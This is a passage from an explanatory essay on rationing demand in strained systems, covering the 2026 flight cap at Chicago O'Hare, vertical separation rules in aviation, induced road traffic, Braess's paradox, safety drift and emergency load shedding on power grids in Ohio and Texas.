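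Managers could set a cap of 100 flights or charge $2,000 a flight. With the charge, airlines will cancel 10 flights when their costs are high and 30 when they are low. The load will therefore be 110 in half of the hours, which is everything the controllers can handle, and 90 in the others. The formula gives

Δ = 1,000,000/(2 × 100²) × (−400 + 100) = −15,000

so the charge is worse than the cap by $15,000 an hour. It saves the airlines $5,000 but adds $20,000 of harm. If harm rose gently instead, with B at −25, the result would be +$3,750 and the charge would be better.

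A cap is therefore better than a price when B is steeper than C, that is, when harm rises quickly with load. This is likely near the bend that Kuntz and colleagues found in German hospitals, or near the point where a network collapses. At half that load, an extra user does little harm, so a price would usually be better. However, the formula assumes straight lines, so it is only a rough guide where harm rises abruptly.

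Managers are usually uncertain about the harm as well as the cost. In Weitzman's analysis, uncertainty about the harm affects the choice between a price and a cap only if harm and cost are correlated. For example, if a holiday rush makes flights more valuable in the same hours that thunderstorms make them more dangerous, a price will allow extra flights when they are most dangerous, which strengthens the case for a cap.

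Weitzman's formula compares two ways of rationing flights, charging for them and capping them. A negative result favors a cap over a charge, but it doesn't show that a cap is better than building a runway, because the formula includes neither the runway's price nor the years it takes to build.

### The cap on flights at Chicago O'Hare

In early 2026, airlines' published schedules for Chicago's O'Hare airport showed more than 3,080 arrivals and departures on peak days of the coming summer, up from a peak of about 2,680 the previous summer. United and American, the two largest airlines there, were competing for market share. AviationPros' *Why This US Airport Has the Worst Runway Taxi Times* explains that O'Hare allots gate space by how much each airline flew the year before. An extra flight could be worth scheduling even if it earned little, because it helped the airline win gates from its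 rival.

American law lets the FAA call airlines to a meeting about a severely congested airport and ask them to cut flights. Airlines that agreed among themselves to fly less might break competition law, so the FAA forbade them to discuss cuts in front of one another and heard each airline's offers separately, according to its notice of the March meeting, *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (FAA, 2026). On 3 March it proposed limiting O'Hare to 2,800 flights a day, and on 18 March it proposed 2,608.

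On 16 April the FAA set the final limit at 2,708. According to its order in the Federal Register, *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport*, the FAA raised the limit again because the city had shown that construction would interfere less than in 2025. The limit is thus a matter of judgement, and it changed by 7% in six weeks. DLA Piper's *FAA issues final scheduling limitations order at Chicago O'Hare for Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the final limit cut the published peak-day schedules by roughly 12%.

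The cap applied from 6 a.m. to midnight and set a separate limit for each half-hour, ranging from 30 to 84 flights. A daily total alone would have let airlines crowd their flights into the most popular hours. The quieter half-hours also gave controllers time to clear a backlog before the next peak. A large airline that exceeded its limits could be fined up to $75,000 for each extra flight. With only a fine, an airline could pay and keep flying, but the FAA could also ask a court to stop the extra flights.

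The FAA divided the 2,708 places in proportion to each airline's approved schedule for summer 2025, so airlines gained no places by publishing extra flights. For example, two airlines might each have flown 1,000 flights a day last year. This year one publishes 1,300 and the other still publishes 1,000, and the regulator caps the total at 2,000. If the regulator divides the places by this year's schedules, the first airline gets 1,130 and the second gets 870, so the second loses 130 flights even though it added none. If it uses last year's schedules, each airline gets 1,000.

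United, which had proposed the largest increase, objected. It wanted the FAA to use the summer 2026 schedules approved in November 2025, or at least to consider the gates United had recently gained. The FAA replied that this would encourage airlines to submit unrealistic schedules to improve their bargaining position. It had used the planned season as its baseline at O'Hare in 2004 and at Newark in 2025, but argued that it was dealing with existing congestion in those cases. The FAA has the better argument, particularly since it had told airlines in October 2025 which baseline it would use to set priorities.

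However, the 2025 baseline removes the reward for inflating a schedule but does not penalize it. An airline that published 300 extra flights lost only those 300, while passengers who had already booked had to change their plans. Relying on past schedules also has drawbacks. Spirit, a low-cost airline, pointed out that it had already halved its flights since their 2024 peak, and a newcomer with no flights in 2025 had no share. Foreign airlines, which the law does not cover, did not have to cut anything. Airlines that left places unused could lose priority for them in the next corresponding season, so they had a reason to fly even when few people wanted to travel.

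### Was the cap about safety?

The FAA chose 2,708 as the number that would allow the most flights without making delays worse than in 2025, so the cap is a limit on delay rather than a safety limit. FAA head Bryan Bedford called safety the agency's "number one priority" in the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Takes Action to Prevent Endless Delays* (2026), and the order refers to safer airspace and less movement on crowded taxiways. But the Federal Register text gives no estimate of how many collisions or controller errors the cap would prevent. Fewer flights probably make controllers' work safer, but the published case for 2,708 is nearly all about punctuality.

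Punctuality figures depend on how "on time" is defined. The FAA's announcement gives an on-time rate of less than 60% for summer 2025, while the order gives an average of about 75%. The lower figure appears to count only flights with no delay at all.

The FAA (2026) moved the start of the cap from 17 May to 2 June because airlines had already assigned their crews. From June to August, O'Hare handled 245,719 take-offs and landings, about 6% more than in the same months of 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago O'Hare Airport breaks summer passenger record* (2026). Traffic could grow even though the cap was close to the previous year's peak, because most days in 2025 were quieter than the peak. Flights averaged about 2,671 a day in summer 2026, compared with about 2,520 a year earlier. Both totals include night and cargo flights, so the comparison with 2,708 is rough. The cap stopped the busiest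 days from getting much busier but let ordinary days become nearly as busy.

Passenger numbers rose by only 2.7%, so the average flight carried fewer people than before. Competition for gates and the rule on unused places may have pushed airlines towards smaller planes, although planners might expect a cap on flights to do the opposite. An increase in cargo flights could also explain part of the drop.

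It is unclear whether the cap reduced delays. In July, Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the airport still had significant delays because of runway construction and weather. In a statement carried by ABC7 Chicago's *FAA extends flights limits at Chicago's O'Hare airport through October 2027* (2026), American argued that the disruption would have been worse without the cap. That is plausible, since 372 more flights on a peak day would probably have added to the delays. But American also benefited from the cap because it held back a faster-growing rival, and there was no similar airport without a cap to compare.

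The FAA had called the order temporary, and it was due to expire on 24 October 2026. On 10 July the agency extended the cap to 30 October 2027 because, according to the extension, *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (FAA, 2026), construction would continue to reduce the airport's capacity through summer 2027. Illinois's two senators, Durbin and Duckworth (2026), asked for an explanation because the city had told them that every runway and taxiway would be open by 1 November. United's commercial chief told investors that he expected the limits to last beyond 2027, since terminal work will close some taxiways at various times until 2034.

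Both big airlines praised the extension, although United had fought the original order. A cap based on past schedules protects established airlines from newcomers and spares them costly competition with each other, so their approval is weak evidence that the cap serves passengers.

The cap also didn't end enforced delays. On 23 November 2026, a month after the cap's original expiry date, the FAA held flights bound for O'Hare at their departure airports for about an hour and a half because too few controllers were available, according to AVweb's *Staffing Shortage Prompts Ground Stop at Chicago O'Hare*. The unit that was short of controllers had 77 in March, against a target of 102. On 24 November, broken equipment led to delays that averaged 47 minutes, as Scripps News' *FAA issues 'ground delay program' at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026) reports. The cap does not change on such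 days. The FAA can respond within minutes by holding planes on the ground, but it had rejected using such daily controls instead of the cap because it considered them unsustainable for a whole summer. It had also used a cap in November 2025, when it ordered flight cuts across the country.

### Where displaced demand goes

Some users refused by one system go to another. United indefinitely postponed ten new routes from O'Hare and added two from San Francisco (Russell, 2026, *United adds 2 San Francisco routes as FAA eases limits*). Moving flights to another airport does little harm if that airport has room for them, but displaced demand becomes a serious problem when users move to a more dangerous system.

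The best-known estimate of such harm comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years and estimated about 350 extra road deaths. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed aboard the four planes.

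An average of earlier years is a crude baseline, because traffic, weather and roads also change. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon adjusted for such factors in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009) and estimated an even larger increase, of 327 deaths a month in late 2001.

Researchers disagree about why the deaths rose. Su and colleagues argued in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009) that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and that stress and impaired driving explained it better than a switch from planes to cars. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* (2012) that deaths rose most where driving had increased most, and that this increase in driving depended more on how many highways and cars a state had than on its distance from New York. This makes it likely that some people died because they drove instead of flying, but stress may account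 for part of the rise in deaths, and the figure of 1,500 is uncertain.

These travellers were also frightened, whereas a cap turns away people who still want to fly. Another study by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, from 2007, examined a case closer to rationing. They found that the introduction of baggage screening, which made flying slower and less convenient, reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. Inconvenience alone can therefore deter people from using a safe system, though how many of them drive instead depends on the length of the trip.

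The harm to people a limit turns away counts against it, as it does when a full ward refuses patients. In an invented example, a cap keeps a million passengers off crowded flights and so prevents one death. If one in five of them drives instead, at a risk of ten deaths per million trips, the cap causes two deaths on the road. If only one in ten drove, the cap would cause as many deaths as it prevents.

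Managers can reduce this harm by choosing whom to turn away. Passengers on a cancelled 200-mile flight can easily drive, while those on a cancelled flight to California will mostly take a later plane. An airline that has to cut flights would protect its passengers best by keeping the short ones. Under the O'Hare allotment, the airlines make that choice, and they have little financial reason to consider deaths on the road.

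## What new capacity achieves and where it falls short

Rationing leaves some users without service, so managers who can safely expand a system have good reason to do so. At the start of this century, aviation authorities made room for more flights by halving the vertical distance between aircraft at cruising height. Other expansions have delivered much less than their builders hoped, and a few may have made matters worse.

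### Six more flight levels

Pilots hold their height by measuring air pressure, and older altimeters were less accurate in the thin air high up. From around 1960, controllers therefore kept aircraft 1,000 feet apart below 29,000 feet but 2,000 feet apart above it. This left seven levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where jets burn the least fuel. Under *reduced vertical separation*, controllers use 1,000 feet throughout this range, which opens six more levels, at 30,000 feet, 32,000 feet and so on up to 40,000. Europe made the change in January 2002 and the United States in January 2005, about twenty years after ICAO began to assess whether it was feasible, according to PARMO's *Safety Seminar* (2026). (PARMO is the organisation that monitors these operations over much of the Pacific.)

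Airlines saved fuel at once. An aircraft burns about 1% more fuel for every 1,000 feet it flies below its best height, and the extra levels meant that fewer aircraft had to fly too low. EUROCONTROL's *Aircraft keep flying higher, creating extra airspace capacity and burning less fuel* (2021) puts the saving from the six levels at more than 300,000 tonnes of fuel a year. Most of the big airlines flying over the oceans, where the change came first, recovered the cost of the equipment within a year.

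The European change raised the number of flight levels from seven to thirteen, an 86% increase, but Kelly, writing for FlightGlobal beforehand, reported that planners expected 20% more traffic in some sectors. The expected gain in traffic was probably smaller because controllers still have to watch every aircraft, whatever level it flies at.

### The equipment and the checks

To fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, an aircraft needs an autopilot that holds the chosen level, an alarm that sounds when it strays, and equipment that reports its height automatically. The American rule, FAA's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum in Domestic United States Airspace* (2003), also requires two accurate altimeters and new software for the usual collision-warning system, because the old version raised needless alarms when aircraft were 1,000 feet apart. Controllers admit a few unapproved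 aircraft, such as some air ambulances and military planes, and keep them 2,000 feet above or below other traffic.

Several organisations asked the FAA to open the new flight levels in stages. It refused because, in simulations, controllers had more work and more chances to make mistakes when the rules differed between levels. Changing everything in one step had led to failure at the London ambulance service, but the FAA could draw on nearly seven years of experience in other airspace.

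An altimeter error is the hardest fault to catch because crew, controllers and collision-warning systems all rely on the same faulty pressure reading, so the aircraft appears to be at the right level. Monitors therefore compare the aircraft's height by satellite positioning with the height that weather data give for that pressure. In April 2025 they found a business jet flying 600 feet too low over the United States, which would have left it only 400 feet above an aircraft on the next level down. Mechanics found a disconnected pressure line and fixed it within eleven days. ICAO requires each operator to have at least two aircraft of each type group measured every two years or every 1,000 flight hours, whichever is longer.

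### A target too small to test by waiting

ICAO set two targets. Errors in height-keeping equipment may cause at most 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, and all vertical errors together, human ones included, at most 5. In simplified form, the risk from equipment is

R = 2 × F × P

where F is the number of times per flight hour that one aircraft passes directly above another on the next level, and P is the chance that height errors have wiped out the distance between them. The 2 is there because a collision destroys two aircraft. If F were 0.05, P could be no higher than one in 40 million. F also rises with traffic, so a busier sky needs more accurate altimeters to stay equally safe.

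Monitors estimate the collision risk from measured altimeter errors and from reports of aircraft at the wrong level, because collisions are too rare to show whether such targets are being met. The FAA pointed out in 2003 that airlines had already flown 19 million hours safely at the reduced separation. But even if the true risk had been ten times the overall target, there would have been about a 62% chance of no collision in that time.

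The 2004 estimates for Europe come from *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (Izquierdo, 2004). The 2025 estimates come from MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) for the Middle East and ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) for Asia Pacific.

| Fatal accidents per billion flight hours | Equipment errors only | All vertical errors |
|---|---|---|
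| ICAO's target | 2.5 | 5 |
| Europe, 2004 | 0.03 | 0.81 to 1.97 |
| Middle East, 2025 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Asia, 2025 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Pacific, 2025 | 0.22 | 5.67 |

In every region, the equipment has performed as its designers promised. The right-hand column is much less certain because it depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Izquierdo concluded that reports from European states were too incomplete to give proper confidence that the overall target had been met, and MIDRMA makes the same complaint about reports from the Middle East.

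In the Pacific, almost all of the risk comes from operations rather than altimeters. Of 147 large height deviations reported there in 2025, 70 came from human errors in handing aircraft over from one control centre to another. Better altimeters cannot prevent such errors. In a 2024 case described by PARMO (2025), a flight plan had expired in the computer system and nobody handed the aircraft over, an error that lasted 100 minutes.

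American controllers may have found the new system easier. According to *Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (DRVSM)*, their errors in this airspace fell by 28% after January 2005, and they had fewer conflicts between aircraft to resolve. However, part of the fall may be due to the change in what counted as an error, since the new rule allowed two aircraft to pass 1,500 feet apart and the old one did not.

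### Beds without nurses

Aviation authorities changed the aircraft, the procedures and the monitoring together. In England in 2020, the National Health Service (NHS) could add beds much faster than it could add nurses. It set up seven temporary Nightingale hospitals for Covid patients, several of them in conference centres. The London hospital opened on 3 April with 500 beds ready and room for about 4,000. It treated 54 patients during the first wave.

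A patient on a ventilator normally has a dedicated nurse. For the London Nightingale, the NHS planned on one intensive care nurse for every six patients, with less specialised staff to help. Even at that ratio, 4,000 patients would have needed about 670 intensive care nurses on every shift, and most of them would have had to leave other hospitals that were also short of nurses. The Guardian reported that April that the hospital had been unable to take about 50 patients, 30 of them because it didn't have enough staff.

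Low demand also helps explain the empty beds. London's permanent hospitals turned operating theatres into intensive care wards and coped better than planners had feared. The national lockdown of 23 March cut infections, and the number of Covid patients in English hospitals peaked at about 19,000 in mid-April. A week before the lockdown, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London had projected that under milder measures alone, patients would need at least eight times as much intensive care as hospitals could provide. The projection may be too high, because people would probably have avoided one another to some extent without being told to, but no building programme could have closed a gap that large in a few weeks.

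The second wave helps separate the two explanations. In January 2021 English hospitals held about 34,000 Covid patients, far more than the previous April, so there was no shortage of demand. The London Nightingale did reopen, but for patients recovering from other illnesses, who need fewer nurses. NHS leaders called the hospitals an insurance policy, but it would have been hard to use them that way without more nurses.

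### Roads that fill up again

Governments can add lanes to a road without hiring anybody to drive on them, but the relief may not last. Duranton and Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011) measures how much traffic follows new lanes in American cities. They compared 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 and estimated

ln Q = a + e × ln R + other factors

where Q is the distance that vehicles travel on a city's interstate highways and R is the length of those highways, multiplied by their number of lanes. The elasticity e is the percentage by which traffic grows when R grows by 1%.

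Governments build roads where they expect traffic, so the traffic may cause the roads. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for differences in road supply that modern traffic could not have caused, using a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railways of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. All three predict where highways run today, but none was chosen to serve the commuters of 2003.

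Duranton and Turner estimate that a city with 10% more lanes would have about 10.3% more traffic (e = 1.03), leaving each lane as full as before. The extra traffic came mainly from residents driving more, firms sending more lorries and newcomers moving in, and little of it came from other roads. The method fails if the old routes affect traffic other than through highways. For example, an old railway may have left behind warehouses that still attract lorries. Duranton and Turner controlled for geography and past population, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

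Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *The Fundamental Law of Highway Congestion Revisited* (Hsu and Zhang, 2014) found an elasticity somewhat above 1 for Japanese expressways. *Congestion in Highways When Tolls and Railroads Matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2022) studied 545 European cities and found that traffic grew roughly in line with road space, but less so in cities that charged tolls. Induced demand therefore depends partly on what drivers pay. These elasticities are long-run averages for whole cities, so they don't show how soon a particular road will fill, or whether a wider road in a shrinking town would fill at all.

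### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen everyone's journey even if it attracts no extra traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes.

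The drivers split evenly, because if one route were quicker, some would switch to it. With 2,000 on each narrow road, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the government builds a link from A to B that takes no time to travel. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and gets through in about 40 minutes, so others copy him. They keep switching because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while a wide one takes 45. In the end everyone takes both narrow roads, and the journey lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver would save time by going back to a wide road, since his journey would then take 85 minutes.

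Whether the link helps depends on how many drivers there are. With 2,000 drivers, it cuts the journey from 55 minutes to 40. It makes no difference at 3,000, lengthens the journey between 3,000 and 9,000, and above 9,000 gives nobody a reason to use it. A test done only in light traffic would therefore miss the delays it causes at higher loads.

Capping the number of drivers on the link would make it a slight improvement on average. If the government let only 500 of the 4,000 drivers use it each morning, they would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5. The average would be 64.7 minutes, down from 65 before the link existed, but the 3,500 drivers kept off it would each take 2.5 minutes longer than before.

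The effect of opening or closing a road is harder to isolate in a real network, because other things change at the same time. Steinberg and Zangwill argued in *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983) that, under reasonable assumptions, a new route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. In *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008), Youn, Gastner and Jeong simulated traffic in Boston, London and New York and found streets whose closure would shorten journeys. Both results come from models in which every driver knows and takes the quickest route. They are a reason to simulate a new link before building it, but not to assume that new links do harm.

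### How organisations use up their margin

In Braess's example, drivers misuse new capacity because each looks after himself. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can similarly misuse its own safety margin. He pictured its daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and its staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of safe operation.

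Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by asking for more output at less cost, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move it towards the third boundary, the limit of safety. Little counters them, because an organisation usually notices its costs and workload every day but doesn't see the safety limit until somebody crosses it. Extra safeguards can hide the limit further, since skipping one check has no visible effect as long as the others still work.

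A collision at one of the new flight levels fits this account well. On 1 July 2002, five months after Europe's change, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane, both flying at 36,000 feet, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone and noticed the conflict too late. The Russian crew then followed his instruction to descend, although their collision-warning system was telling them to climb. German investigators found that managers in Zurich had for years tolerated one of the two night controllers leaving to rest when traffic was light, a practice that had looked harmless until the collision.

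Woods and Hollnagel argue in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006) that organisations run every system at the edge of its capacity, and use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace. They call this the *law of stretched systems*. A hospital with a quicker scanner, for instance, books more patients instead of giving its radiographers a rest.

When regulators reduced vertical separation, they used much of the safety gain from better altimeters to add capacity, though they did so openly and against a published target. They could have kept aircraft 2,000 feet apart and taken the whole gain as extra safety. In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) calculate that a further reduction to 500 feet, based on satellite positioning, could in theory meet the technical target by a small margin. They add that collision-warning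 systems and the jamming of satellite signals would have to be dealt with first.

### Is there evidence beyond accidents?

Case studies are a poor test of Rasmussen's account because investigators look for drift after an accident, and they would probably find similar shortcuts at many organisations that never had an accident. The law of stretched systems is also hard to refute if busy systems count as evidence for it and idle ones are treated as not yet stretched.

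Experiments support part of the mechanism. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who learned that earlier rovers had survived by luck were more willing to drive on than those who didn't. A manager might similarly come to trust a practice only because it hasn't failed yet, although a short exercise can't show how a real organisation behaves over ten years.

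Economists have tested *risk compensation*, a related claim about individuals, on a much larger scale. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman examined the seat belts, padded dashboards and other equipment that American law began to require in cars in the 1960s. He estimated how road deaths depended on income, speed, drinking and other factors from 1947 to 1965, then predicted deaths in the following years without the rules. Total deaths roughly matched his prediction, but fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than predicted. He concluded that protected drivers had taken more risks.

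Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit of the safety rules now looks wrong. Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman had included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing quickly and whom the rules did not protect. Other critics showed that his result depended on the form of his equation. A better test came when American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, which let researchers compare states with and without them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that higher belt use reduced deaths among occupants and did not significantly raise them among other people.

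Some people do compensate, however. When a taxi company in Munich fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its cars, those cars had about as many accidents as the rest, and their drivers braked harder and drove less carefully. Hedlund's *Risky Business* (2000) suggests why the findings differ. People are more likely to compensate when they notice a safety measure, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour and are free to do so. A taxi driver can feel the brakes work and earns more by driving faster, while most people soon forget about their seat belt.

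By these criteria, organisations that gain capacity resemble the taxi drivers. An airline manager, for example, knows that a new runway has opened, profits from using it and can change the schedule. Drift after an expansion is therefore more plausible than the seat-belt studies alone suggest, but nobody seems to have measured it across a large sample of organisations.

### Keeping a limit after the expansion

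Defenders of expansion have a good reply to the induced demand argument: the extra users get something they want, so a new road that fills up still benefits people. How much the extra users gain depends on what keeps more people from joining them. Suppose a new lane cuts a journey from 30 minutes to 20, and new drivers join until it takes 30 again. The old drivers then gain nothing. The new drivers could have made the same 30-minute journey before and chose not to, so most of them probably gain little, though some may have moved to the city for other reasons. If a toll or a cap kept the journey at 20 minutes, the old drivers who still used the road would save ten minutes, though they would have to pay any toll, and the new drivers would be those who valued the trip most. Duranton and Turner recommend charging for congested roads.

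A cap also protects the margin. Suppose the managers of the invented airspace open new sectors and raise the safe limit from 100 flights an hour to 130, and airlines respond by asking for 150 instead of 120. If the managers admit all 150, the load will exceed the limit by 20, as it would have if they had admitted all 120 before the expansion. If they cap the load at the new limit, 30 more flights an hour can fly than under the old cap, at the same judged risk. The expansion can therefore succeed even though the managers still turn away 20 flights an hour.

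The cap must actually restrict use, though. In the Pacific airspace that PARMO monitors, estimated vertical risk rose from 18.6 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in its previous report to 25.4 for 2024, both above ICAO's target of 5. Controllers there received more training and engineers corrected the software, but aircraft kept using the extra flight levels.

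## Rationing over minutes, months and years

The *lead time* of new capacity is the time between the decision to add it and the day operators can rely on it. Until then, those in charge can only restrict demand, accept more risk or let the service get worse, even if they have already paid for the expansion.

Suppose the managers of the invented airspace, with demand of 120 flights an hour and a safe limit of 100, decide to open new sectors, and the controllers for them take three years to train. If demand stays the same, the managers have to turn away 20 flights an hour for three years. If demand grows by 5 flights an hour each year, the average number they turn away is

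E + gL/2 = 20 + (5 × 3)/2 = 27.5 flights an hour

where E is the present excess, g its yearly growth and L the lead time in years. By the end the excess is 35, so sectors with room for only 20 more flights would be too small on the day they opened. With a lead time of six years, the average rises to 35 flights an hour, and the managers have to keep turning them away for twice as long.

### Minutes: disconnecting customers to save the grid

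Grid operators sometimes have only minutes to act. Grids store very little of the electricity they carry, so power stations must produce it as customers use it. In North America the generators on a grid turn in step, at a frequency of 60 hertz (cycles a second). If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the spinning machines give up some of their own energy and slow down. The frequency then falls each second by

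r = 60 × D / (2S)

where D is the shortfall in megawatts and S is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. On an invented grid with S = 300,000, the loss of a station supplying 1,500 megawatts would lower the frequency by 0.15 hertz a second, taking it from 60 to 59.4 in four seconds.

Normally other stations raise their output within seconds and stop the fall in frequency. If they have no output to spare, operators have to reduce the load. Low frequency can make turbines vibrate and damage their blades, so stations disconnect to prevent this, which makes the shortfall worse. *Load shedding* means cutting off some customers who are already connected to keep the rest supplied. Automatic switches do this when the frequency drops very low. Before that happens, operators can order local utilities to disconnect a given number of megawatts, and the utilities try to rotate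 the cuts so that no district goes without power for long.

A power line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags, and it can fail if it touches a tree. Under the North American rules in force in 2003, a grid had to be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator at any moment. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to make the grid ready for another.

For example, three lines might supply a city, each able to carry 500 megawatts. Their full capacity is 1,500 megawatts, but the safe limit is 1,000, because two lines can carry that much if the third fails. Once one line has failed, the safe limit drops to 500. If the city is using 1,000 megawatts and operators can't find power elsewhere within 30 minutes, they have to disconnect half the city, even though the two remaining lines can still supply all of it.

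If a second failure would black out only this city, cutting 500 megawatts to protect 1,000 makes sense only when that failure is more likely than not. But if the failure would spread and cut off 60,000 megawatts, the cut makes sense whenever the chance is above 500/60,000, or 1 in 120. (This counts only megawatts lost, and assumes that both outages last equally long.)

### The load that Ohio did not shed

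On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio touched trees and failures mounted around Cleveland and Akron, but operators kept their customers connected. Investigators found that FirstEnergy, the local utility, might have prevented the wider blackout by cutting its load there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. At 4:06 p.m. the failures began to spread out of control. Within seven minutes the blackout had reached much of the northeastern United States and Canada, and 263 power plants had shut down.

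The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) puts the power loss at 61,800 megawatts in an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Operators have reason to hesitate before shedding load, because people will see the blackout they caused but not the one they prevented, and the trouble will often pass if they wait. The investigators later recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. Managers who limit demand in other systems face the same difficulty, but they usually have more time to defend the decision before they act.

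### Texas, February 2021

Texas operators shed load in time, but many people still died. During a severe freeze in February 2021, power stations failed across the state just as people needed heating. For more than two days, from 15 to 17 February, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the highest winter load Texas had recorded. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards.

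ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, first ordered utilities to cut load at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. Power stations kept failing, and the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds, according to ERCOT's chief executive in a report by S&P Global (2021). If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected. The operators had less than five minutes left, which was too little time to repair a frozen power station or build a new one.

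ERCOT kept some customers disconnected for nearly three days in a row and shed up to 20,000 megawatts at a time, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Two neighbouring grid operators also cut load, bringing the combined total to 23,418 megawatts, the largest controlled load shedding in American history. Texas utilities had trouble rotating such large cuts among customers. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

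At least 210 people died, and most of the deaths were connected to the power outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Some customers lost power because the weather brought down local lines, so load shedding didn't cause all of these deaths. But rationing clearly killed some people, even though a collapse of the whole grid would have cut off power to many more people.

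The cuts also reduced the supply of electricity. FERC and NERC found that load shedding had cut power to gas facilities that fueled power stations. ERCOT had not expected this, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by an association of Minnesota utilities. The weather also caused outages at gas facilities, and investigators couldn't separate the two effects because nobody had identified many of the critical facilities beforehand.

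If each megawatt of load shed reduces generation by φ megawatts, operators facing a shortfall of D have to shed a total of

T = D + φT = D / (1 − φ)

With a shortfall of 10,000 megawatts, they would have to shed about 11,100 if φ were 0.1 and 20,000 if it were 0.5. Nobody knows the value of φ for Texas. Utilities can reduce it by listing the gas plants, compressors and other facilities that power stations depend on and keeping them connected. They have to make that list months ahead, because there is no time to do it in the few minutes before a collapse.

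Texas also had years to prepare its power stations for cold weather. A freeze in February 2011 forced operators to shed load, and that August investigators published a report on its causes with recommendations. By 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021, rationing was the only choice left. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* again called for stronger rules on preparing for the cold.

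### Weeks: the flight cuts of November 2025

In autumn 2025, the United States lost some of its air traffic control capacity because of staff absences, although its equipment was intact. Congress had failed to agree on a budget, and the resulting government shutdown left controllers working without pay from 3 October. More of them stayed away from work as the shutdown continued. The FAA had too few controllers even before the shutdown, as its head acknowledged in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration*.

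The FAA tracked the shortage by counting *staffing triggers*. These are actions it takes to reduce traffic when it has too few controllers, as Behm (2026) explained to Congress. For example, it may space aircraft further apart or hold them on the ground. The FAA normally records a few triggers almost every day, according to Bedford, but it recorded 81 on 8 November.

By then the FAA had decided that these daily measures were not enough. Its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025), issued on 7 November, required airlines to cut their domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports. The cut began at 4% that day and was to rise to 6% on 11 November, 8% on 13 November and 10% on 14 November.

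Airlines chose which flights to cancel, but no operating company had to cut more than 15%. This cap protected regional routes and probably kept some travellers off the roads. The FAA counted cancelled slots as used, so airlines did not forfeit them. Exceeding the limit carried a fine of up to $75,000 a flight, as it later did at O'Hare. The FAA also allowed commercial space launches only at night and let understaffed facilities refuse services such as practice approaches and help for parachute flights.

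The cuts never reached 10%. On 12 November, the day the shutdown ended, the FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) held them at 6%. The order also let the agency change the percentage by posting a short notice on its website. The FAA lowered the cut to 3% on 15 November and cancelled the order at 6 a.m. on 17 November, ten days after the first cuts.

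The FAA's announcements give these counts of staffing triggers:

| Day in November 2025 | Required cut | Triggers announced the same day | Triggers announced later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 8 | 4% | | 81 |
| Tuesday 11 | 6% | | 11 |
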